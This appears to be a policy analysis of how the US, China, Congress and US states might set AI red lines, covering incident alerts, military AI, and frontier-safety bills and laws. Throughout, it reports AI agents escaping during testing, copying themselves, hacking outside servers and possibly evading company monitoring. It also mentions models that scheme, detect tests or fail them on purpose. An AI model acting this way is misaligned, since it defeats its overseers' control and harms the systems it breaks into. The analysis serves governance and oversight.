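Berkowitz wrote that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which suggests two leaders talking in a crisis. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers might be a better model for most AI incidents. Washington and Moscow opened them in the late 1980s to send each other notices at any hour, for example of missile launches.

If an American company's agents escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and some of them broke into a company's servers in Shenzhen, the American developer would probably notice first and would have to tell its own government. The Super Intelligence Force already tells AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models, so it could collect such reports, but nobody has publicly given it this role. An official would then decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on to China. A threshold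 set too low would send the receiving office so many notices that it would stop reading them carefully, while one set too high would delay the warning until after the damage.

A useful alert would describe what the agents had done, how to recognise their traffic, and whether the developer could still stop them. An official in Beijing would confirm receipt and pass the details to the people who defend Chinese networks, who would block the traffic and look for copies of the agents. This depends on somebody answering, and in February 2023 China declined a call between the two countries' defence chiefs after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

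The channel's main benefit may be preventing mistaken blame. To the company in Shenzhen, a break-in by a runaway agent would look much like an attack by American intelligence, and an early explanation might stop the Chinese government from retaliating. But a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message as an alibi. The receiver would want evidence, such as logs from the escaped system, and the sender might not want to reveal how its agents get into other people's networks.

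Very little of this procedure has been written down. Neither government has said publicly which officials would run the channel or what they would do after receiving a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen summit. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives the fullest list of gaps. The piece, which draws on conversations with people involved in China's negotiations, said the governments still had to settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what to do about a side that fails to report. Those people said the negotiators had left the details for November because time was very short in September.

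The last gap in the Chinese list is the hardest to close. A government that sends an alert tells its main rival that one of its own leading developers has lost control of a system, and perhaps how. Without a penalty for silence or a benefit for reporting, officials will often be tempted to wait and hope nobody notices.

The channel would also miss some incidents. Bessent described it as a way for either side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This leaves it unclear who should send the alert when a criminal in another country downloads an open Chinese model and uses it to attack an American bank. The channel also wouldn't alert other countries, such as Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government database.

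### From Bessent's speech to the Shenzhen summit

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10, Bessent gave the clearest American account of the talks. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them subject to human judgment.

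The exchange on testing is the part of the talks so far that comes closest to what the scientists want, because the Venice scheme depends on tests that experts in different countries accept. But officials can compare methods without examining each other's models or acting on what they find. They will probably begin with general questions, such as how to tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. A detailed account of how American testers measure hacking ability would also show China what the Americans can and cannot detect. CAISI's staff have the relevant experience, but their mandate treats Chinese developers as adversaries, and Bessent did not say whether they would take part.

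Two days later a China Daily editorial called it contradictory for Washington to promote AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China. The two policies can coexist. Throughout the Cold War the United States kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union while negotiating arms control treaties. But Chinese officials may withhold cooperation on testing until they get concessions on chips. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions further.

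Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that they held hands and hugged briefly but reached no settlement on chips. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi again said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

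Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimal guardrails would be good, but that they had not discussed what the minimum would be. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls this an agreement in its headline, which is more than his remarks support. On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Still, his position had moved a little since September, when he wanted no new guardrails.

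It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue met in November. Both governments had promised an exchange by the end of the month, and Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. No separate session has been reported, so the leaders' conversation may have been the whole exchange. If so, the technical questions that the negotiators put off in September are probably still open.

### The understanding on military decisions

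The most specific result of Shenzhen emerged a day later, in a television interview. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. He put it in three ways, and they do not mean the same thing:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
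- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should begin "without a human being involved".

A commander might order an attack with a swarm of drones and let the software choose each target. Bessent's first version would probably forbid this, because no human is involved in deciding whom to strike. Whether his second version would forbid it depends on whether one strike is a "major" action, a term Bessent did not define. His last version would permit it, because a human started the operation.

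Bessent cited no written text. Xinhua's report of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but nothing about military decisions. Without Chinese confirmation, the only account of what both sides accepted comes from the US. Bessent may still be right, since governments often leave things out of their accounts of a summit.

Bessent mentioned no means of verification, and one would be difficult to devise. The same weapon can be set to fire with or without an officer's approval, and satellites cannot detect that software setting. Inspectors would need access to command systems, which neither military is likely to grant. They might have more success studying training manuals and exercises, which at least show how a military expects to use its weapons.

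A ban on AI starting a major military operation by itself would be a red line, because it would rule out a specific use whatever the safeguards. The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons was a red line for the same reason, and Bessent's version would extend it well beyond nuclear weapons. So far, Bessent's version is an official's summary of a conversation. It would become usable, even without inspections, if both governments published the same sentence and defined "major", because each could then hold the other to it. The planned memorandum on military crisis communications might be a place to put it.

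Bessent defended the understanding by saying it had "nothing to do with competition". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* similarly argues that rivals can agree on what neither wants to happen. But Bessent applied the argument only to the armed forces. He said attackers were using dangerous Chinese AI models, and told CNBC that the best defence was for American labs to stay ahead.

### The agreed items and the Beijing red lines

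None of the five red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024 covers military command, so the understanding does not bring them closer to adoption. The other items address subjects covered by most of the red lines but do not adopt any of them.

| Beijing red line | Closest item in the talks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Rogue agents as a shared risk, and a channel that could carry a warning about an escaped copy | A ban; the alert would go out after the copying |
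| Power seeking | Xi's call to keep AI under human control | Any description of forbidden behaviour |
| Assisting weapon development | Non-state actors as a shared risk | Any reference to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Non-state actors in cyberspace as a shared risk, and the incident channel | A limit on what models can do, or on hacking by the two governments themselves |
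| Deception | An exchange of practices for testing models before release | Any mention of models that fail tests on purpose |

The public accounts do not settle whether the scientists influenced any of this. Neither government's AI passage credits a scientist or a draft, but such texts rarely credit anyone. "Human control" and testing before release both appear in the IDAIS statements, but also in many other places. For one article, Yuyuan Tantian interviewed central participants in track-two talks (unofficial meetings of experts from both countries) and quoted people from the Chinese negotiating side, so the experts and the negotiators were at least speaking to the same commentators. Proving influence would take firmer evidence, such as a distinctive phrase from a draft or an official who recalls using a draft.

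A draft could help most with the unfinished definitions. Yuyuan Tantian has called for the governments to decide first what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. The Beijing signatories described one candidate for such a behaviour, a system copying itself without human approval. Negotiators could use that description as a trigger for alerts, which would also give them the agreed definition they would need before banning the behaviour.

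### Why Washington accepts a channel with Beijing and not a UN process

A channel between two governments creates no new authority. Each side decides what to send and can stop whenever it likes, so the administration's complaint about centralised control does not apply. China also has no bloc of friendly states there to outvote the United States, as it might at the UN.

Competition with China also favors bilateral talks. The administration's strongest argument against limits is that China would ignore them while American companies obeyed. A UN declaration signed by 150 countries that have no frontier developers doesn't address that concern, whereas even a modest understanding with China involves the one competitor that worries Washington. The agenda is also easier to control in bilateral talks. Kratsios had complained that international discussions of AI brought in social equity and climate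 change, and Bessent can keep both off a list of incidents and tests.

China can accept the arrangement for almost the opposite reason, because it gives up nothing at the UN. On September 28 a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new mechanism, which looked closer to American thinking, meant China was changing its position. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Yuyuan Tantian wants the bilateral discussions to make room for more countries' voices, the kind of expansion Washington has resisted.

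The same features that make the channel acceptable to Washington make it less useful for a red line. Either government can abandon it without breaking a treaty, and neither has to publish what it agreed to. Britain and France, which wanted common safety standards or at least a serious UN debate, have no part in it.

### Whether the talks disprove the closure

There is a good case that the talks weaken the claim that the federal government is closed to red lines. Negotiating with other states is one of the four jobs of a counterpart, and the administration is now doing it with China, the country that matters most. Bessent has put rogue agents and testing before release on the agenda, and Trump has gone from rejecting guardrails to accepting minimal ones in principle. There was nothing like this in January 2025. The officials are also more senior than in Biden's talks. A Treasury secretary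 and a vice premier met in New York, whereas lower-ranking officials held the Geneva session.

The same events also support scepticism about the talks. The Treasury leads them, and the officials named in public accounts of the New York meeting deal with finance and trade. In the earlier dialogue, China's science ministry at least took part as a supporting agency, Geopolitechs reported. No public account mentions independent scientists taking part this time, or any way for them to submit a proposal. Trump ruled out new guardrails on the day of the Washington summit, and five days later he ruled out cooperating with Xi on governing AI.

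The Treasury's leadership of the talks is weaker evidence of closure than it looks, because Bessent already had a working relationship with He, sits on the Super Intelligence Force, and was the cabinet member pressing for the channel. A science agency with less access to Trump might have achieved nothing. The main drawback is that AI is now negotiated alongside tariffs, rare earths and farm exports. The leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the trade truce, which expires in January 2027, but a dispute over soybeans could still interrupt talks about runaway agents.

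The absence of scientists and Trump's remarks are harder to explain away. The talks reopen negotiation, but only on subjects the two governments choose, and they place no new duties on developers. The American delegation still has nobody whose job is to read red lines drafted by scientists.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has offered to compare how the two countries test models before release, but Abiri's proposal would also require him to discuss what happens when a model fails. The White House has so far left that decision to the developer.

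## What Congress can do without the White House

Congress could pass a law setting out what a developer must do when a model fails a test. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Congress can also fund tests, demand documents and approve treaties. The president can block some of these actions much more easily than others.

| Power of Congress | Possible use for a red line | How the president can block it |
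|---|---|---|
| Statute | Ban a behaviour and punish developers that allow it | Veto the bill, or decline to enforce the law |
| Appropriations | Pay for tests, or forbid agencies to spend money on a prohibited use | Veto the bill, or withhold the money |
| Annual defence bill | Give orders to the Pentagon, including the NSA | Veto, though Congress overrode Trump's veto of this bill in January 2021 |
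| Hearings and subpoenas | Hear the scientists in public and obtain test results | No veto, but he can withhold the executive branch's documents |
| Senate consent to treaties | Approve a limit agreed with other states | Refuse to negotiate, or to ratify after the Senate has agreed |

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the general threshold in Biden's reporting rule. The Energy Department would set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release such a system, even as an open model, without complying. Violators would face penalties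 of at least $1 million a day.

The bill addresses behaviors similar to those in two of the Beijing red lines. The senators define "scheming behavior" as an AI system deceiving its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. Within 360 days, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including an analysis of the self-replication abilities its testers had found.

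But the bill punishes a developer for avoiding the tests, not for failing them. If a model copied itself to another server during an evaluation, the developer would get a report on the risk but could still release the model. The energy secretary could recommend containment measures or propose a licensing system to Congress, but could not refuse a release. The release ban also covers only access outside the developer's custody, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that escaped during testing in July 2026.

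The definition of a loss-of-control scenario would also need revising. It includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which describes a chatbot that answers in French when asked for English. Testers would have to separate such mistakes from the behaviour the scientists fear, and the bill provides no method for doing so. The computing threshold is hard to change. The secretary could propose a new one, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Meanwhile, better training methods may produce equally dangerous models with less computing.

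Supporters regard the bill as a first stage. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, found only small problems with the bill and valued it as an institutional foundation. That seems right, because an office that already has the weights, the testers and a legal right of entry could enforce a red line if it also had the power to refuse permission.

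Even that power would depend on a president willing to use it. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and repeatedly extended that instruction. Congress can reduce this risk by letting state attorneys general or injured people sue to enforce a law themselves, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill gives neither that right.

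### The rival bills and their status

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Alarm was high that month after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products might threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and that industry-led evaluations were not enough (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The House left for a six-week recess without acting. At the end of the month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election.

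| Bill and sponsors | What it would do | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Mandatory federal tests before release | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee; sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Risk frameworks, outside audits and incident reports from large developers | Introduced in the House on July 23 |
| Kill switch bill (Lieu, Moran) | A shutdown mechanism, which Homeland Security could order a company to use | Introduced in the House in July |
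| Kill switch bill (Kennedy) | A shutdown mechanism that only the company controls | Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent on September 16 |
| Superintelligence ban (Sanders) | A prohibition on superintelligence | No vote scheduled in mid-September |
| Thune-Klobuchar bill | Unpublished; builds on an earlier bill about innovation and accountability | Under negotiation in September |
| CAISI bill (Obernolte) | A permanent legal basis for the federal testing body | House Science Committee approved it in June |

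Any bill that has not become law by January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said in Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that he thought a broad law was impossible before the midterms and probably also in the "lame duck" weeks after them.

The FRONTIER Act has the broadest support in the House, but it is mostly a transparency bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, from model documentation to regular assessments of catastrophic risk. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging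 Face. A containment rule would be the best place in the bill for a ban on unapproved self-copying, because a model that copies itself to an outside server has by definition escaped containment. The bill would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, which has lost it support among safety advocates and some Democrats.

A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill comes closer to the scientists' demand at Ditchley Park that governments shut down any system that crosses a line. But a company's switch only works on computers the company controls, so the order would not stop a copy if the model had already copied its weights to somebody else's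 server.

Some senators were prepared to go further. A draft under negotiation in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and given Washington the power it lacks to block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senators would have paired this with an override of state AI laws, so states would have given up some of their own power in exchange.

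Congress has passed one narrow AI prohibition during Trump's second term, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It was the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's June 2026 list of selected AI bills (Steptoe, 2026). Trump signed the act, and his wife had campaigned for it. It applies to users and the websites that host the images. It was probably much easier to pass because it requires nothing of the companies that train frontier models.

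### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The next morning, with votes still being counted, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats could end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives.

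With those numbers, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Hawley would be an obvious first candidate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone votes. Finding four senators looks feasible, but finding 11 would require far more Republicans to defy a president who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

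Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law within months that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. He argues that Republicans will now be more willing to defy Trump, that AI companies will soften their opposition, and that Trump may sign something he would once have refused. The first two claims are plausible. The third is a guess, made the morning after the election, and Trump's mixed remarks in Shenzhen two weeks later did not settle whether he would sign. Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto any federal bill.

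The change of leadership is more certain. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that AI companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium would hand China the lead. From January he will no longer decide which bills reach the floor. Control of the Senate Commerce Committee, which has had the Hawley-Blumenthal bill since 2025, will pass from Ted Cruz of Texas to the Democrats. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, wants strong federal standards and independent testing, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). So bills that waited in 2026 for a hearing or a vote may well get one in 2027.

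### Money and a legal basis for the testers

Commerce Secretary Lutnick could rename CAISI and rewrite its duties by press release because no statute fixed them. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to change that. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress allowed CAISI for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte of California, called that insufficient. He proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet tell how much the work would cost. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire.

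An authorisation only permits spending. The money comes from separate appropriations bills, and appropriators can ignore the authorised figure. They can also attach instructions. For example, they could set aside $5 million for tests of self-replication and require a public summary of whether any American model had crossed the threshold. Trump would have to veto the whole spending bill to stop this, which might shut down part of the government.

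President Trump could also sign a bill that funds AI tests and then withhold the money. In 2025 his administration withheld about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved, and the Supreme Court let it do so while the lawsuit continued. A few million dollars for AI tests would be a less likely target, but such funding has less legal protection than it used to.

A spending bill can also prohibit things, usually by forbidding an agency to use any of its funds for a named purpose. This binds federal agencies firmly, and it suits red lines on the government's own conduct, such as a ban on giving an AI system command of a weapon. It would do very little to restrain a private company that trains models with its investors' money.

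### Hearings and document requests

The first job of a counterpart is to receive proposals, and Congress has already done this, at least informally. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS dialogue, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired, with Hawley as its senior Republican. Russell recommended a kill switch that must operate if a system breaks into other computers or replicates itself. Two years later, the same two senators introduced a bill that mentions self-replication and scheming. This sequence doesn't prove that Russell's testimony led to the bill, but it connects a scientist to an American legal text more clearly than anything in the executive branch does.

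The House may later create a permanent venue for these questions. Before the election, Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House, Solender reported. Such a committee could invite the IDAIS signatories, including the Chinese ones, to explain what they mean by human approval for an AI system to copy itself, and could publish the exchange. House select committees often cannot send bills to the floor, so another committee would still have to take up any bill.

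Obtaining documents is harder. When members asked in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on some systems, they received no public explanation. By then OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI examines, had asked policymakers to give the testing body more money and support, ABC News reported. In January, committee control will give Democrats subpoena power, as Bracy (2026) explains in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, so they will be able to legally demand documents.

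The administration could still refuse to produce documents. Presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege over internal papers, and the resulting lawsuits can outlast a Congress. If the House held an official in contempt, the Justice Department, which answers to Trump, would decide whether to prosecute. Committees would do better to start with the companies, which cannot claim the privilege. A committee could subpoena OpenAI for the logs from July, the company's own replication tests and whatever CAISI had told it about its models. The Senate can also delay the president's nominees until the administration produces the documents.

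### The defence bill and nuclear weapons

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and members attach many other policies to it because it is so likely to become law. Trump vetoed the act in December 2020, and both chambers overrode the veto, the only override of his first term.

By October 15, 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the bill for 2027, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The two chambers still had to agree on one text. The separate bill that funds the Pentagon was further behind. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft for its members in mid-November.

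The defence bill is a suitable route for red lines because the NSA, which already assesses models' hacking ability, is part of the Defense Department. Congress could use the bill to order the agency to test for self-replication too and report the results to Congress. It could also make the Pentagon appoint the outside assessors that the Federation of American Scientists proposed, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already works under defence contracts. Developers could still decline to submit their models unless Congress also made submission mandatory.

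Congress has already put human control of nuclear weapons into US law. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The section only states policy, with no penalty or ban on spending, and its "should" is weaker than the "shall" that legislators use for a duty. It is also narrower than the Pentagon's published 2022 policy of keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as executing it. Under the 2024 wording, software might be allowed to recommend a launch to the president as long as people carried out the order.

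Lieu, Senator Edward Markey and others had proposed a firmer bill in 2023 that would have forbidden federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. A commander who broke that rule would have been spending money illegally. Congress did not enact the bill, and chose the milder wording a year and a half later.

The provision is a limited precedent. It shows that Congress can put a red line in the defence bill, and it gives committees a standard to hold later administrations to. But the Pentagon had already adopted this limit, and Biden had agreed on it with Xi a month earlier. Congress has not yet imposed an AI red line on a president who objected.

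### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Congress can do the least on its own in treaty-making. The Senate must approve a treaty by two-thirds of the members present, but only the president can negotiate one. Senators can pass resolutions asking him to start negotiations, but he can ignore them. Scientists and Congress eventually worked around such a refusal over nuclear testing.

In the mid-1980s the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It wanted tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, and it argued that nobody could verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for each side's scientists to place seismometers near the other country's test site. By July, Americans were recording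 ground movements at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet site.

The instruments mattered because of a dispute over how rock affects estimates of a nuclear test's size. Analysts estimate the size of an underground explosion from the strength of its seismic waves, and the hard rock of Kazakhstan carries waves better than the ground in Nevada, so a Soviet test could look larger than it was. Measurements inside the Soviet Union helped correct the estimates and showed that stations there could detect small explosions. But after the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, its authorities had the American instruments switched off during tests.

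In August 1986, weeks after the first station opened, the House voted 234 to 155 to halt all but the smallest US nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same and accepted monitoring. The measure was an amendment to the defence bill. In October, before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik, House leaders dropped it in return for Reagan's promise to seek Senate approval of two older treaties that capped the size of tests. Democrats won the Senate that November, but the Senate kept blocking a halt to testing.

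Congress finally imposed a moratorium on nuclear testing in 1992, in a bill that funded energy and water projects. The bill stopped tests for nine months, allowed a small number afterwards for safety and reliability, and banned them from late 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush disliked the limits, but the bill also funded a giant physics laboratory in his home state of Texas, and he signed it a month before an election.

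The monitoring was partly responsible for this. It disproved the claim that Moscow would never let foreign instruments near its test site, and it gave supporters in the House a working example in 1986. It probably also made it easier for the two governments to measure each other's explosions in a joint experiment in 1988. But six years of monitoring and votes did not produce a moratorium while the Soviet Union remained a rival. By 1992 the Soviet Union had dissolved, protests had helped close its test site in Kazakhstan, and Russia had stopped testing. The United States also had much less reason to design new warheads. The end of the Cold War therefore probably explains the moratorium's timing, and the scientists' work helps explain why Congress had a tested idea ready.

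The 1992 law came as a rivalry was ending, which the scientists did not control, but the AI rivalry with China shows no sign of ending. Congress could more easily copy the law's condition, by banning unapproved self-replication in American models and letting the ban lapse if a Chinese developer released a model that did it. This would answer much of the fear of falling behind. CAISI could supply the evidence, since it already tests Chinese open models, but it could not see what Chinese companies do with models they don't release.

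Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from another country, but a self-replication test produces no such signal, so scientists would also need another method of verification. As a first demonstration, an American and a Chinese university could each run the same replication test on an open model and publish their scores. If the scores differed, negotiators would at least learn which step of the test to define more precisely.

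## What US states can and cannot do

Three states have passed laws that impose duties on frontier model developers, which Congress has not done. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. A state can therefore do the fourth job of a counterpart, binding developers, more easily than any federal office can at present. But the Constitution keeps states out of most diplomacy, and the Trump administration wants to displace their AI laws.

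### Why a state can reach a frontier developer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* names all three as examples of firms SB 53 covers. New York and Illinois can regulate developers that have customers in those states. New York's RAISE Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a developer could avoid it only by staying out of New York altogether.

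The Supreme Court gives states a good deal of room to regulate the sale of products made elsewhere. In 2023 it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small crates, although farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. By the same reasoning, a state could probably ban the sale of an AI model that fails a safety test, wherever its developer trained it.

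Developers are unlikely to build a separate frontier model for each state, so they tend to follow one large state's rule nationwide. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states had effectively set a national compliance standard. The states have much less power over Chinese developers. Anyone in Chicago can download an open Chinese model, and the Illinois attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no office or bank account in the United States.

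### What the three laws require

The RAISE Act and SB 315 take most of their definitions from SB 53, often word for word.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations; the heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
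| Publications | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments | Same | Same, but the framework only from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed every two years | A disclosure statement, renewed every year |
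| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits a year later |

None of these laws bans a model because of what it can do. They require large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, a developer could report that its new model gives expert help with a nerve agent, describe its safeguards and release the model, if its own framework allowed this.

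The registration rules look stricter than they are. From January 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, according to the amended act on the New York State Senate website (2026). The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, but no information about the model's safety. A company that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties. Still, the IDAIS signatories have asked for registration since their first meeting, and a legislature could later add a safety condition to the existing form.

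The Illinois audits are new in American law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial stake in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditors will check whether a company has kept to its framework and the act's other rules, but they do not have to find out whether a model can copy itself. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required audits, from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. None of the three laws gives state officials the right to test a model.

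The companies found these duties acceptable. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously. The maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

### How much of the Beijing list is in SB 53

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI model must also cause the harm in one of the ways listed in the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The definition excludes harm from information that is already public and from lawful activity of the federal government, so it largely excludes military uses.

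| Beijing red line | Closest wording in SB 53 | What SB 53 leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Copying that threatens no disaster, and any self-improvement the developer wants |
| Power seeking | The same clause, or theft and extortion without human oversight | Influence that a system gains by legal means |
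| Assisting weapon development | "Expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Help below expert level |
| Cyberattacks | A cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Attacks that threaten less than the thresholds |
| Deception | Not a catastrophic risk, but deceiving the developer to escape its controls can be a reportable incident | Deception of regulators, and the mere ability to deceive |

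SB 53 closely matches the Beijing red line on weapons, but its thresholds make it much narrower on the others. The Beijing signatories wanted to rule out any system able to copy itself without human approval and help. Under SB 53, a model that copied itself to a rented server and then did nothing would matter only if the developer could foresee that the copying might contribute to a disaster. A cyberattack on one hospital that killed ten patients would violate the Beijing line on cyberattacks, but a risk of that size would fall below SB 53's threshold.

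The incident-reporting rules have a similar gap. In all three states, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. As far as is publicly known, the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 hurt nobody. OpenAI might have had to report the incident to California under the clause on deception, if the agents had used their message board to get around the company's monitoring. But that clause also requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it excludes tests designed to draw out deception. A company could therefore dispute whether it had to report such an incident within the 15-day deadline.

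Congress's leading bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk almost as California does. Its definition of a critical incident is broader, covering any loss of control of a frontier model, with or without injuries.

The provision that penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks may be the most useful one for the red-line drafters. If a company promised never to release a model able to replicate without approval, and then released one, the California attorney general could sue. The company could delete the promise first, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A developer must also describe how it incorporates international standards into its framework, so an international standard for testing self-replication could enter company frameworks in California without any new law, although a company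 could still base only a weak commitment on it.

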